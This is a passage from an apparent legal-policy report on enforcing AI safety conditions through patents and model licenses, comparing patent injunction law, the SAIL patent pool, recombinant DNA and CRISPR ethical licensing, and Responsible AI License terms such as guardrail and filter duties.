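This test is hardest to meet for an owner that makes no product. It loses no customers to the infringer, and if it earns its income from royalties, a court can calculate what it is owed. Alston & Bird cite a study in which permanent injunctions fell by 91.2 percent for such owners after *eBay* and by 66.7 percent for companies with products. Patent Progress' *DOJ Misses the Mark on Injunctions* (2025), from an advocacy site that defends the *eBay* rule, counters that operating companies still obtained 86.5 percent of the injunctions they sought. The study counts all injunctions, while the 86.5 percent is a success rate among companies that applied. A nonprofit that holds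 patents only to enforce safety terms would have no product, so it would be in the group that has more difficulty getting an injunction.

Damages are a poor substitute for a safety condition, because a company can pay them and keep running an unfiltered model. The nonprofit could argue that the model endangers the public, but the first part of the test for an injunction concerns the patent owner's own injury. Danger to other people counts only toward the part about the public interest. If the US government uses the patented invention, the owner can get only compensation.

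A recent case shows that a patent owner without a product can come close to winning an injunction. In October 2025 a Texas jury found that Samsung had infringed four patents belonging to Collision Communications, a licensing company, and awarded more than $445 million. Collision then asked for an injunction. Judge Rodney Gilstrap refused in May 2026, though he declined to rule out injunctions for companies like Collision. *Categorical Rules Cut Both Ways* (Crouch, 2026) reports that Gilstrap found Collision had shown irreparable harm and that money was inadequate. He based the finding of irreparable harm partly on Collision's competition with Samsung's own engineers for design work, which a safety nonprofit would be unlikely to have. He refused the injunction because Collision offered too little evidence on the other two points, hardship and the public interest. Collision has appealed, according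 to Law360's *Federal Circuit Told Injunction Against Samsung Is Warranted*.

Rich (2026), on the blog Patent Docs, points to a footnote in Gilstrap's opinion. At trial, Collision had argued that its technology was central to Samsung's products and had no good substitute, which helps increase damages. Afterward it had to argue that Samsung could give up the technology within a month. A safety licensor would face the same conflict. The more a model depends on a patented technique, the more leverage the owner has in negotiations, but the more disruptive an injunction becomes. The licensor might do better to ask for a narrower order that lets the company keep using the technique once it restores the missing safeguard. Such an order would burden the company much less, and the licensor could more easily prove that it serves the public interest.

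US policy has shifted in favor of injunctions. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the Justice Department and the patent office supported them in three cases. In one, *Collision*, the agencies argued that patents are unique and hard to value, so money may be inadequate even for an owner that makes no products. *Motion Drawing US Government's Interest in Expanding Access to Injunctive Relief* (RPX, 2025) reports that in another, Radian Memory Systems, also suing Samsung, withdrew its request. By March 2026, none of the three cases had produced an order. A bill in Congress, the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, would go further by having courts presume that an owner who wins should get an injunction unless the infringer shows otherwise.

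The third case was before the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block infringing imports and doesn't apply the *eBay* test. The commission is of little use against model weights because the Federal Circuit held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that its power covers physical articles, not digital transmissions.

Making injunctions easier to get would help a safety nonprofit, but it would also help every other patent owner that doesn't sell a product. Mullin (2026), in *The Justice Department Wants To Give Patent Trolls More Power*, argues that most technology patent suits already come from companies that buy patents to extract payments. The change could easily do more harm than good for a developer that wants to use patents for safety but also has to defend itself against such suits.

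### Choosing what to patent

Patents on safety techniques give a safety organization very little leverage. In the worked case, suppose the developer's patent covers the safety filter. Once the first user removes the filter, nobody who runs the model is using the patented invention. A patent on a safeguard therefore burdens only the people who want to use the safeguard, and can't force anyone to keep it.

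Conditions on a safety technique could also slow its adoption. A developer might settle for a worse filter to avoid the reporting duties attached to a better one. Anyone who wants a safety technique to spread should probably license it freely. Publishing it without patenting it costs even less and prevents others from patenting the same thing later.

A patent gives its owner leverage over AI developers when it covers a technique they need to make a model capable or affordable, such as a more efficient way to train or run it. A company can't avoid the license's safety terms without giving up the performance the technique provides. Universities used this kind of leverage in biotechnology by attaching safety terms to patent licenses for basic laboratory methods.

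To own such patents, a safety organization must either invent techniques that make AI more powerful or buy the patents from someone who has. Inventing such techniques may speed up the development the organization worries about, particularly since a patent publishes the method. Buying the patents takes a lot of money, and the technique must still be in use when the organization tries to enforce its terms. A large AI company that already does this research doesn't face the same dilemma, but it must be willing to use its patents this way.

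### Who owns AI patents, and what they have given away

Most of the valuable patents belong to large technology companies. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reports that IBM, Meta and Microsoft hold thousands of AI patents, and that Alphabet, Nvidia and Amazon also have considerable collections. Chinese owners may have more than any of these companies. Scherer cites Stanford University's estimate that China accounts for 74 percent of AI patents filed from 2010 to 2024, though a count of patents doesn't show how many cover something essential.

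Many of these companies acquire patents mainly to deter lawsuits, and some promise to use them only for that purpose. Under a defensive pledge, the owner won't sue people who use its inventions unless they sue first. This protects developers from one another, but the owner also gives up its leverage to enforce safety conditions, because it can't sue someone who misuses a model but never sues anyone. To keep that leverage, the owner has to write an exception for misuse into the pledge. Maling recounts a broader promise by OpenAI, which undertook as a nonprofit to open its patents to the public.

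Developers can also give patent rights away through the license on a model. Under Apache 2.0, for example, each contributor explicitly grants every recipient a free, worldwide and permanent license to any of the contributor's patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. If the developer in the worked case had released its model under Apache 2.0, it couldn't later use those patents to stop someone from building weapons with that model. The grant covers only the released work, so a competitor that writes its own version of the same technique gets no rights from it.

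The Apache patent grant ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. The Linux Foundation designed a newer license, OpenMDW, for AI models. According to Mondaq's *AI Drives Need for New Open Source Licenses*, an OpenMDW licensee who brings such a suit loses all its rights to the model, unless it is responding to a suit against it. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA will use the latest version for future releases of several of its model families, including Nemotron. Some AI companies therefore already accept terms that automatically end a licensee's rights for bringing a patent suit, and a developer could use the same mechanism against a licensee who removes a safeguard.

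### The SAIL Foundation

Patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, would give a safety condition the most leverage. In April 2026 Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft founded the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), whose members license these patents to one another. The founders sit on its board, Block and Figma joined as members, and eBay and TD Bank Group are board observers.

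Members can use one another's patents to develop and sell foundation models and the software that supports them, including training software. The license doesn't cover hardware, user applications, user interfaces or versions of a model for a particular field. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) says the license is worldwide, royalty-free and non-exclusive, and that members can't transfer or sublicense it. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. Scherer notes that this is a fraction of what a patent dispute usually costs.

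The members contribute very unequally. By Scherer's figures, IBM owns about 60 percent of the patents that would qualify, Microsoft about 32 percent, and Anthropic 0.3 percent. However, about 41 percent of Anthropic's own patents would qualify, compared with 4 percent of IBM's and 3 percent of Microsoft's.

The stated purpose of the license is to speed up AI development. In its launch announcement, the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) says members should spend their money on research, not on "legal friction". Neither the announcement nor CMS's summary of the license mentions a safety condition, so a company can apparently join, use the other members' patents and train any model it likes. This is a step backward for safety licensing, because a member that later wanted to impose safety terms through its foundation-model patents could not impose them on the other members, who already have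 permission to use those patents.

SAIL doesn't remove all of this leverage. Its members can still set terms for outsiders, which in April 2026 included OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI. Because members can't grant sublicenses, someone who downloads a member's open-weight model doesn't automatically get a license to the other members' patents. That person would have to argue that the member's authorized release exhausted those patent rights.

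The same structure could also include safety terms. SAIL is modeled on the Open Invention Network, whose thousands of members agree not to assert their patents against the Linux operating system and related software. A network of that size could make a safety commitment a condition of membership, and a company that refused would risk patent lawsuits from its members. SAIL is still far too small for this, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. SAIL's founders would also have to want such a term, and a company with few patents to lose may not care about being left out.

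## Safety terms in recombinant DNA and CRISPR patent licenses

Two biotechnology licensing programs show how safety terms work when a whole industry wants the patented technique. Stanford University planned a safety term in the 1970s for its recombinant DNA patents. The Broad Institute, a research center run with MIT and Harvard, has restricted what companies may do with the gene-editing tool CRISPR since 2014.

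### Stanford's question to the NIH

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California and their colleagues reported a way to make it and copy it inside bacteria. Bacteria given the right gene could produce insulin cheaply, but scientists worried that someone might create a dangerous microbe and let it escape.

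The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US biomedical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment (laboratory precautions) and a level of biological containment, such as using weakened bacteria. They applied to researchers with NIH funding, so private companies could ignore them.

Stanford had applied for a patent in 1974, and Niels Reimers, who ran its licensing office, was working out how to license it. In *Licensing Plan*, a confidential draft, Reimers (1976) wrote that Stanford couldn't "legislate morality", keep a licensee away from hazardous research or prevent an accident. But he expected Stanford to have some influence, because a prudent company wouldn't spend heavily on a product it might have no right to sell. He therefore proposed asking each company, before it got a license,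 to acknowledge the hazards and agree to take precautions.

Reimers was also worried about Stanford's reputation. If a dangerous microbe escaped, the public might blame the universities for profiting from the technology, whether or not their licensing had contributed to the escape. One of his three objectives for the program was to minimize controversy.

In June 1976, Stanford vice president Robert Rosenzweig asked the NIH to review its policy on recombinant DNA patents. The NIH had a say because it had helped pay for the research. A standing agreement let Stanford own inventions from government-funded work, subject to conditions meant to protect the public. The NIH consulted scientists, companies and members of the public on whether to add conditions for recombinant DNA. The NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed under DHEW Support* (1977) listed options including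 giving the patents to the public, transferring them to the government, and leaving them with the universities but requiring licensees to follow the guidelines.

Commentators generally supported using licenses to extend the NIH guidelines to industry. Companies had reservations about mandatory compliance, but most found it acceptable if the NIH adapted the guidelines to industrial work. Few people saw licensing as a lasting answer. *Statement on Patent Policy* (Fredrickson, 1978), the NIH director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reported that several commentators considered it "at best a make-shift solution" because regulating through patents is difficult. The NIH analysis also concluded that patent agreements were not an adequate substitute for legislation.

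Of the federal agencies consulted, only the Justice Department objected to treating recombinant DNA inventions like any others. It wanted the government to own all those that came from government-funded research, because the public interest in them was so great. Government ownership would have given a public body control over the safety terms, but few other commentators wanted it.

In March 1978, Fredrickson decided that universities could keep their patents, but their agreements with the government would change to require licensees to meet the guidelines' containment standards whenever they produced or used recombinant DNA. Congress was then considering bills that would have imposed the standards on everyone and made the license term unnecessary. None passed, so the makeshift license term stayed in place.

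### How the safety clause lost its force

Stanford's final license seems to have required less than Fredrickson's decision did. In the interview *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents* (Reimers, 1998), the licensing director recalled that he first wrote a clause requiring companies to follow the guidelines and send evidence of it to the NIH or its parent department. The NIH didn't want to become an enforcement agency, so Stanford softened the clause. Reimers remembered the final wording as roughly that companies would make efforts to follow the guidelines.

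He was speaking from memory about two decades later, and the signed wording is hard to find. There also seems to be no public record of Stanford enforcing the clause. If he remembered the clause correctly, it would have been difficult to enforce. A company whose containment failed could say it had made an effort, and without regular reports Stanford would probably not have learned of the failure. Stanford had no laboratory inspectors, unlike the seed companies that later had to monitor farmers growing insect-resistant Bt corn. The agency with the expertise to check compliance had declined to do it.

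The clause also came late, because Stanford had no patent to license until December 1980. Its application was delayed while the Supreme Court considered whether living organisms could be patented. The first group of companies paid for their licenses in December 1981, more than five years after the NIH issued its guidelines. Fear of the technology had been greatest before Stanford had a patent to license, and by 1981 the NIH had relaxed many of its rules.

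Stanford offered non-exclusive licenses for an entry fee of $10,000, and 468 companies took one. The two universities earned about $255 million from the licenses, and Stanford settled disputes over the patents without litigation.

Reimers deliberately kept the royalty low, and the first licensees paid half a percent on end products such as proteins. He wasn't sure how much the patents covered, and Stanford had no rights outside the United States, so a company might have used the process abroad and imported the product. A low royalty gave companies little reason to challenge the patents or move production abroad, though one Stanford alumnus wrote to complain that the university could charge far more. Reimers also refused to give Genentech, then a new biotechnology company, exclusive rights to make a large class of proteins, because he wanted everyone to be able to use the technique.

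Licensees weigh safety duties as well as fees, and a company that finds the combined burden too great will challenge the patent or look for another technique. Stanford's license was so cheap that few companies would have given it up over even a strict promise to follow the guidelines. The NIH's reluctance was therefore probably a bigger obstacle to a strong safety clause than resistance from industry.

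### The Broad Institute's bans

CRISPR lets researchers disable, replace or insert DNA at a chosen place in a genome. The Broad Institute owns some of the most important patents on it, and in September 2016 it announced that it had licensed them to the seed company Monsanto for use in agriculture. Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, a statement by the Broad's chief business officer, lists three restrictions on agricultural licenses:

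- **Gene drives.** Licensees may not use CRISPR to make a gene drive, which causes nearly all of an organism's offspring to inherit a chosen gene, so that it can spread through a wild population. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria, but it could also disrupt ecosystems.
- **Sterile seeds.** Licensees may not create plants whose seeds won't grow, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. The ban doesn't apply to plants that are naturally sterile.
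- **Tobacco.** Licensees may not modify tobacco, except for research that isn't aimed at selling tobacco or to manufacture other products, such as therapeutic proteins, in the plant.

The Broad had already limited medical uses in its 2014 license to Editas Medicine, which gave Editas exclusive rights to develop human therapies. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) reports that Editas agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells, such as eggs and sperm, for any purpose. Editas also agreed not to modify animal cells to create or sell organs for transplant into people. The Broad now refuses to license its technology for any human germline editing, which makes changes that later generations inherit. The Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* reports that the institute has granted more than 200 non-exclusive licenses since 2014.

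These bans are much clearer than a promise to make efforts, because whether a company has made a gene drive is a factual question. A company that wants to sell a new crop or therapy also usually has to show it to a regulator. But a clear ban can still be narrow. Sherkow (2017), in *Patent protection for CRISPR*, reads the license as essentially requiring Monsanto to let farmers save and replant their seed, though the restriction Rozen describes forbids only one way of stopping them. Monsanto could sell fertile seed and still prohibit replanting, as it did with the soybeans in *Bowman*.

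The bans' effect on behavior is uncertain. Rozen notes that nobody had sold sterile seeds commercially, although the idea was decades old, and that US agencies already oversaw many of these issues. A company can easily agree not to do something it never planned to do. The bans would be tested if a licensee saw a large profit in a forbidden use, but no such case is well known.

### Kevin Esvelt's plan for gene drives

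The Broad's restrictions mostly concern companies. Academic and nonprofit researchers can use its gene-editing patents without a written license, so they have no license terms to break. According to Guerrini and colleagues, Kevin Esvelt, an MIT scientist who works on gene drives, planned to enforce gene-drive patents against researchers, including academics, who don't disclose what they intend to do and what safety and ethical issues it raises.

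Esvelt's plan would let the research go ahead as long as other people could examine it first. Early disclosure matters because a gene drive can be very hard to stop once it has spread through a wild population, and by the time researchers found a harmful side effect, it might be too late to act. According to Feeney and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, Esvelt also expected patents to work faster than government and across borders.

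Sherkow finds the idea promising but sees gaps in how an owner would enforce it. The owner would struggle to detect infringement by a laboratory that keeps its plans secret. The owner would also face the usual limits on patents, such as their territorial reach and the difficulty of getting an injunction without a competing product. A laboratory that earns nothing from its research would probably owe little in damages. The threat of enforcement may still work, because most universities don't want a public dispute over a secret gene-drive experiment, and disclosing the experiment costs much less than a lawsuit.

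### The case for ethical licensing

Guerrini and colleagues call this practice ethical licensing and argue that more patent owners should adopt it. As with AI licenses, its main advantage is speed, because the owner can decide alone. The owner has often also developed the technology, so it may be the first to notice a dangerous use.

Courts can enforce a license, unlike most professional guidelines, and the license can set penalties in advance. The two sides can tailor the restriction to what each licensee does, and a company may be more willing to follow a rule it negotiated than one imposed on it. The restriction ends when the patent does, which Guerrini and colleagues see as useful because the license can hold back a controversial technology while society decides how to handle it. They want licensing to complement regulation, not replace it.

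The argument that licensing can act faster than governments is strong when a technology already has a patent owner. Once the Broad had decided to ban gene drives, it could put the ban into its next license while governments were still debating the subject. There is less support for the argument that licensing makes safety terms enforceable. Guerrini and colleagues cite no case in which an owner sued a licensee over an ethical restriction, and the Stanford clause shows how little a term may do if nobody checks compliance.

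Ethical licensing also has drawbacks for the owner. A restricted license is worth less, so the licensee will usually want a discount, and an institution that depends on patent income may not want to give one. The owner also has to make hard judgments about people it knows little about. Guerrini and colleagues ask, for example, how a licensor should treat a technology that affects genetic sequencing of native peoples who might oppose the research. Owners may also disagree about which uses to ban, so one might prohibit a use that another is willing to license.

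### Objections to private control

Feeney and colleagues welcome ethical licensing when its aims are good but don't think it is enough. They object mainly that it lacks democratic legitimacy. A patent owner can act quickly because it doesn't have to consult the public, and the people affected can't vote the owner out if they disagree. Owners with worse aims can use the same legal power.

Myriad Genetics owned patents on two genes linked to cancer, BRCA1 and BRCA2, and used the patents to stop competitors from offering wider and cheaper tests for cancer risk. The Supreme Court struck down key parts of the patents in 2013, but by then Myriad had built a large database of gene variants that its new competitors couldn't match. This undermines the argument that patent power is safe because it is temporary, since an owner can use its years of control to gain an advantage that outlasts the patent.

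Even a patent owner with an ethical motive may impose a rule that others find unreasonable. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which manages patents for the University of Wisconsin, restricted some uses of its human embryonic stem cells while Congress was threatening to limit funding for such research. Many scientists thought the restrictions served religious purposes and had no place in secular research, according to Sherkow, but they had no vote on the license terms.

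Another worry is that owners won't keep their restrictions once there is a lot of money to be made. Feeney and colleagues point out that public service was a major aim of the recombinant DNA program and that universities have since become much more commercial. With CRISPR, for example, the Broad and the University of California both passed important licensing rights to companies, which Sherkow notes have duties to their shareholders and not to the public. The Broad dealt with part of this problem by writing its ban on embryo editing into the Editas license, so Editas couldn't simply drop it.

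The objection about legitimacy is weaker when a license repeats a standard set by a public body. The NIH developed its guidelines through a scientific advisory committee and asked for public comment before extending them through licenses, so Stanford didn't make up its own rules. The Broad consulted outside experts but chose its own restrictions, though its ban on sterile seeds follows a moratorium recommended under a United Nations convention in 2000.

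Some critics would use patents but give governments control over the restrictions. Feeney and colleagues discuss policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy's proposal for a government committee that would decide when to restrict gene-editing patents, modeled on US control of atomic weapons patents in the 1940s. Feeney and colleagues prefer an ethics committee at the World Trade Organization. A country could adopt the committee's recommendations and refuse to grant or enforce a patent unless its owner followed them worldwide. Restrictions would then depend less on the owner's goodwill, but governments would first have to agree on the rules, a slow process that ethical licensing was supposed to avoid.

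### When several owners hold patents

Stanford managed all the recombinant DNA patents for both universities, so every company faced the same licensor, but CRISPR has had several. In 2017, Sherkow identified three groups with foundational patents or applications, one led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, one by Feng Zhang of the Broad, and one by Virginijus Šikšnys of Vilnius University. By then, the Broad had won the first round of its US dispute with Doudna and Charpentier's side, while patent authorities in Europe and China had favored Doudna and Charpentier.

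Rival patents can strengthen or weaken safety terms. If a company needs permission from two owners, it has to obey both licenses, so the stricter rule applies and either owner can block a dangerous use alone. If either owner's technique would work, the company can choose the license with fewer restrictions, so competition favors the owner who imposes the fewest. A company could also avoid CRISPR licenses altogether by using older gene-editing tools, such as zinc finger nucleases, though CRISPR is cheaper and more accurate.

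Owners can avoid some of this competition by licensing jointly. The Broad Institute now offers agricultural licenses together with the seed company Corteva, and a joint license can apply one set of restrictions to both owners' patents.

### The gene-edited children in China

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited. He had used CRISPR to alter the CCR5 gene, hoping to make them immune to HIV. According to Feeney and colleagues, he ignored established ethical and legal guidelines and later claimed that a third gene-edited child had been born.

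Four years earlier, the Broad Institute had banned its commercial licensee, Editas, from editing embryos, but that ban did not bind He Jiankui, who worked at a university. The Broad asks academic researchers for no written license, so he had probably never promised it anything. An owner with a valid Chinese patent might still have sued him for infringement, but China had favored Doudna and Charpentier's side, so the Broad might not have been the right one to sue. The public learned of the experiment only after the twins' birth, when no injunction could undo it. The Chinese authorities, not a patent owner, punished him.

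The case fits what Reimers predicted in 1976. He thought a license might discourage a company from investing in hazardous research, but doubted it would have any practical effect on a scientist determined to do a dangerous experiment. A company needs the right to sell its product for years, and the patent owner can take that right away, but someone who wants to be the first to do something may not need to sell anything.

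The more realistic purpose of the Broad's restriction is to stop companies from building a business on embryo editing, so the births don't show that the restriction is useless. Many countries already prohibit the practice, so if no such business appears, it will be hard to tell whether the license or the law prevented it.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

In the recombinant DNA and CRISPR licensing programs, few parties owned the patents, the technique was hard to replace, and licensees were easy to identify. Stanford could also rely on an existing public standard. AI only partly shares these advantages.

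The biggest difference between licensing recombinant DNA and licensing AI is ownership. Stanford could set terms for an entire industry with three patents, but no single owner is known to control a technique that every AI developer needs. SAIL's members have also already given up this kind of leverage over one another.

AI models are also easier to replace than recombinant DNA was. A biotechnology company that rejected Stanford's terms had no good alternative. Someone who dislikes an open-weight model's license can often download a similar model with fewer restrictions for free. Strict terms may therefore drive away the users whom the developer most wants to restrain. This is less of a problem for a developer whose model is far ahead, but that lead may not last.

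How easily an owner can identify its licensees depends on what it is licensing. Only a limited number of companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they are as easy to find as Monsanto was. So is a cloud company that hosts a developer's closed model. In these cases, the two sides can negotiate a detailed agreement, and the developer can check what the other company is doing. People who download an open-weight model are more like He Jiankui, because the developer may not know who they are and some have no business to lose. Biotechnology companies also usually need a regulator's approval before selling a drug or a new crop, whereas someone can usually put an AI product online without showing it to a regulator first.

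AI has safety standards but no close equivalent of the NIH guidelines, which assigned specific precautions to each type of experiment. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, but it wrote them itself and can change them. If a public body set comparable levels for AI models, a licensor could require compliance in a single sentence instead of writing its own rules. The licensor would still need someone to check compliance. Stanford had a detailed public standard but still ended up with a weak clause, because it had counted on the NIH to receive evidence of compliance, which the NIH had not yet agreed to do.

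## Writing the safety condition

AI developers have no public standard like the NIH guidelines to refer to, so they write their own safety terms. Many start from a Responsible AI License (RAIL).

### From ethical guidelines to license terms

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea to 2018. Researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM then formed the RAIL Initiative and released one license for source code and another for finished software. VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI* gives an example of what they wanted to prevent: an insurer using a fitness app to raise its customers' premiums. Christopher Hines, the patent lawyer who wrote both licenses, expected "several legal challenges".

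*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020), presented at a conference in 2022, makes the case for behavioral use licenses. Companies and governments had published many ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them. The paper shows that a guideline can become a license term with little rewriting. For example, the Montreal Declaration, a statement of AI principles, holds that people should know when an AI system made a decision that affects them, and the matching license term requires the licensee to tell them.

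Contractor and colleagues also wrote terms based on the known weaknesses of particular models. One weather model was trained only on data from the northeastern United States and forecast badly elsewhere, so their sample term bans using it outside that region. Licensing suits this kind of rule because a developer, unlike a legislature, usually knows where its model fails.

In May 2022, BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, published a RAIL with 13 banned uses for its language model BLOOM. The license also covers models trained on BLOOM's output. OpenRAIL-M, a general version for other models, followed with almost the same text. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Stability AI adapted the BLOOM license for its image generator Stable Diffusion. By April 2023, the scientific society AAAI was offering RAILs to researchers who published at its conferences (AAAI, *RAIL License*,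 2023).

The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that restricts uses and requires anyone who passes the material on to keep at least the same restrictions. "Open" means that the material is free and that users can put their own license on their versions, as long as they keep the restrictions. The "M" in OpenRAIL-M stands for "model".

### How many models have use restrictions

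In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted the licenses on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Of the 174,163 model repositories with a license, 41,700 (24.0 percent) used a RAIL, up from 209 in September 2022. Only Apache 2.0 was more common.

These numbers overstate how many developers chose to restrict use. The largest group of RAIL models turned text into images, and the researchers attribute the group's size to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who modifies Stable Diffusion and shares the result has to keep its restrictions, so many of the 41,700 repositories probably inherited their license. RAILs also fell to fourth place when ranked by downloads instead of repositories.

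McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on the same site and found that only about 650,000 had a license. Of those, 12.1 percent had RAILs and 61.5 percent had open-source licenses. The researchers describe RAIL adoption as growing, and the number of models with RAILs had grown, to about 78,000, but their share of licensed models had halved since January 2024. The real decline in share may be steeper, because the 2025 study treats any license with use restrictions as a RAIL, while the 2024 study counted Llama 2's license separately.

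The 2025 study also looked at which restrictions people choose. The researchers ran a public website that generated licenses from ten mandatory clauses and up to fifteen optional ones. In 14 months, people created 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. All of them ban use for weapons or warfare, but only because that clause was mandatory.

The most popular optional clause, a ban on intentionally deceiving people, appeared in 25 percent of the licenses. Bans on defaming or harassing others (24 percent) and on breaking the law (23 percent) came next. Clauses about activities that risk death or injury were among the least popular, at 13 and 14 percent. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing physical harm. Users may also have thought the mandatory weapons ban covered the worst cases.

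No optional clause appeared in more than a quarter of the licenses, so the people who wrote the mandatory list decided most of what these licenses forbid. None of the 25 available clauses requires a user to keep a model's safeguards.

### How real terms differ

Most RAIL terms prohibit a use, but licenses that target the same harm can differ in scope. BLOOM's license forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy for Llama also forbids promoting or facilitating harassment, so it could apply to someone who builds a tool for harassers. Google's policy for Gemma prohibits generating content that "may harm" people, which could cover content that never hurt anyone.

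Later drafters narrowed some of BLOOM's terms. BLOOM's license bans giving medical advice, while the license from BigCode, a related project on models that write code, bans only medical advice intended to replace a professional's. BLOOM's license also prohibits impersonating others. BigCode's prohibits it only "for purposes of deception", which doesn't rule out parody. The narrower terms are fairer to honest users, but they require the licensor to prove what the user intended.

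Safeguard duties are rarer. In April 2025, NVIDIA's *Open Model License Agreement* (2025) automatically ended the rights of anyone who disabled, bypassed or weakened a safety guardrail in the model. Read literally, this applied even to a user who replaced a poor filter with a better one. By October, NVIDIA had added an exception for users who replaced a guardrail with a "substantially similar" one suited to their use. The new version is more sensible but harder to apply, because a court would have to compare the two guardrails.

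*FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md*, the license for one of Black Forest Labs' FLUX image generators, requires users either to maintain filters against unlawful or infringing content or to have the output reviewed before distributing it. It doesn't require any particular filter, so the term stays workable as filters improve. But the term covers only unlawful or infringing content, so it wouldn't stop someone from making harmful images that are legal.

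### Choosing between a condition and a promise

Drafters can create a condition with wording such as "provided that", as in *Jacobsen*. Under *MDY*, however, breaching the condition supports an infringement claim only if the breach involves conduct that copyright reserves to the owner.

BLOOM's license contains both promises and conditions. Its list of banned uses begins "You agree not to use", which sounds like a promise, so someone who uses BLOOM to harass a neighbor probably hasn't broken a condition. The license also makes its copyright permission irrevocable, so BigScience might be unable to withdraw it from the harasser. But the license allows people to distribute the model "provided that" they pass on the restrictions, the same wording that created a condition in *Jacobsen*. Someone who reposts BLOOM without its restrictions has therefore probably broken a condition.

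BigCode fixed some of these weaknesses. Its license makes obeying the use restrictions "a condition to the grants" and no longer calls the copyright permission irrevocable. It also states that it is both a contract and a license of copyright and patent rights. This may be the most valuable change, because copyright probably doesn't protect the weights.

NVIDIA's October 2025 license goes further and makes every right depend on the user's "full compliance" with all its terms, which range from guardrails to export law. Under *MDY*, this wording alone wouldn't turn a banned use into copyright infringement. Automatic termination might help more, because any copying after a user's rights end is unlicensed, even if the original breach had nothing to do with copying. However, a court that follows *MDY* could treat termination as another attempt to turn conduct the owner dislikes into infringement.

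In the worked case, the developer could write its filter duty as a promise:

> You agree to keep the safety filter on whenever you run the model, and not to share the model without it.

It could also write the duty as a condition:

> You may copy, modify and share the model, provided that every copy you share includes the safety filter, switched on by default.

The first user broke the license term by removing the filter and reposting the model, whether the term was written as a promise or a condition. If it was a promise, the developer has a contract claim, but damages could be close to zero because the model was free. If it was a condition, the first user had no permission to share that copy. The developer can then sue the first user for infringement and the second user for copying the reposted version, if copyright protects the weights.

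The condition covers less conduct because it doesn't reach someone who turns the filter off on their own computer without sharing anything. It could also fail completely if copyright doesn't protect the weights, because the first user wouldn't have needed permission or promised anything. The developer should therefore include both sentences and, like BigCode, state that the license is also a contract.

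Black Forest Labs has written nearly the same duty as a condition and as a promise. The license for FLUX.2 klein permits use "if you" filter or review the output, which reads as a condition. Under the company's *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, the customer "must" do so, which reads as a promise unless another term makes the permission depend on it. A promise is less risky with a paying customer, who has clearly agreed to a contract, than with an anonymous downloader.

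Rewriting the weapons ban as a condition would achieve little under copyright, but it would matter if the developer also had a patent on how the model runs.

### How terms fail

The license for JSON, a common data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues point out that most users can convince themselves they aren't doing evil. Their own sample ban on spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda" has a similar problem, since people who spread propaganda rarely call it that. A court could apply their weather term much more easily, because it would only have to find out which region the forecast covered.

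A clear term can still ban harmless or useful work. BLOOM's license requires users to disclose in every context that text is machine-generated. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that this affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. A notice that a machine wrote the text would make it look less ordinary. BigCode later limited the duty to public contexts, but that narrower duty would still apply to a hidden message posted online.

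Even a ban on illegal use can cause trouble. BLOOM's license forbids any use that violates an applicable national or local law. In a country that outlaws criticism of the government, a dissident who writes a leaflet with BLOOM would break the license as well as the law.

Many developers write or choose licenses without a lawyer. One of the four McDuff and colleagues interviewed for the 2024 study said licensing was "not our expertise". Standard licenses help, but everyone who uses one also copies its mistakes. For example, the sample license by Contractor and colleagues lets the licensor post a notice on its own website that the licensor violated the license, presumably a mistake for "licensee".

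OpenRAIL-M, the general version of BLOOM's license, is unclear about who has to enforce it. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) notes that anyone who passes the model on must "require" users to comply, which could mean only warning violators or could mean suing them. Mitchell would have the license explicitly state the duty to enforce, add a duty to report suspected violations to the original developers, and let victims of misuse enforce the restrictions themselves.

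Safety terms can also conflict with other licenses. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used copyleft license, doesn't let people add restrictions when they pass on the code. So a developer who builds on GPL code can't release the result under a RAIL, though they could if the code were under Apache 2.0.

Restrictions on training data can cause similar problems. The Allen Institute for AI first released its training dataset Dolma under a license with use restrictions, then switched to an open one. The 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues reports that the switch allowed the institute to release its OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

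Some duties are nearly impossible to check. Under BLOOM's license, users must make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version, but BigScience can't see which version someone runs on their own computer. Like Stanford's clause about making efforts to follow the guidelines, this duty gives the licensor very little to enforce. BigCode dropped the latest-version duty. Black Forest Labs can partly check its filter duty because, according to the model card for *FLUX.2 dev*, it may contact known deployers at random to verify that they use filters or manual review.

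### The open-source objection

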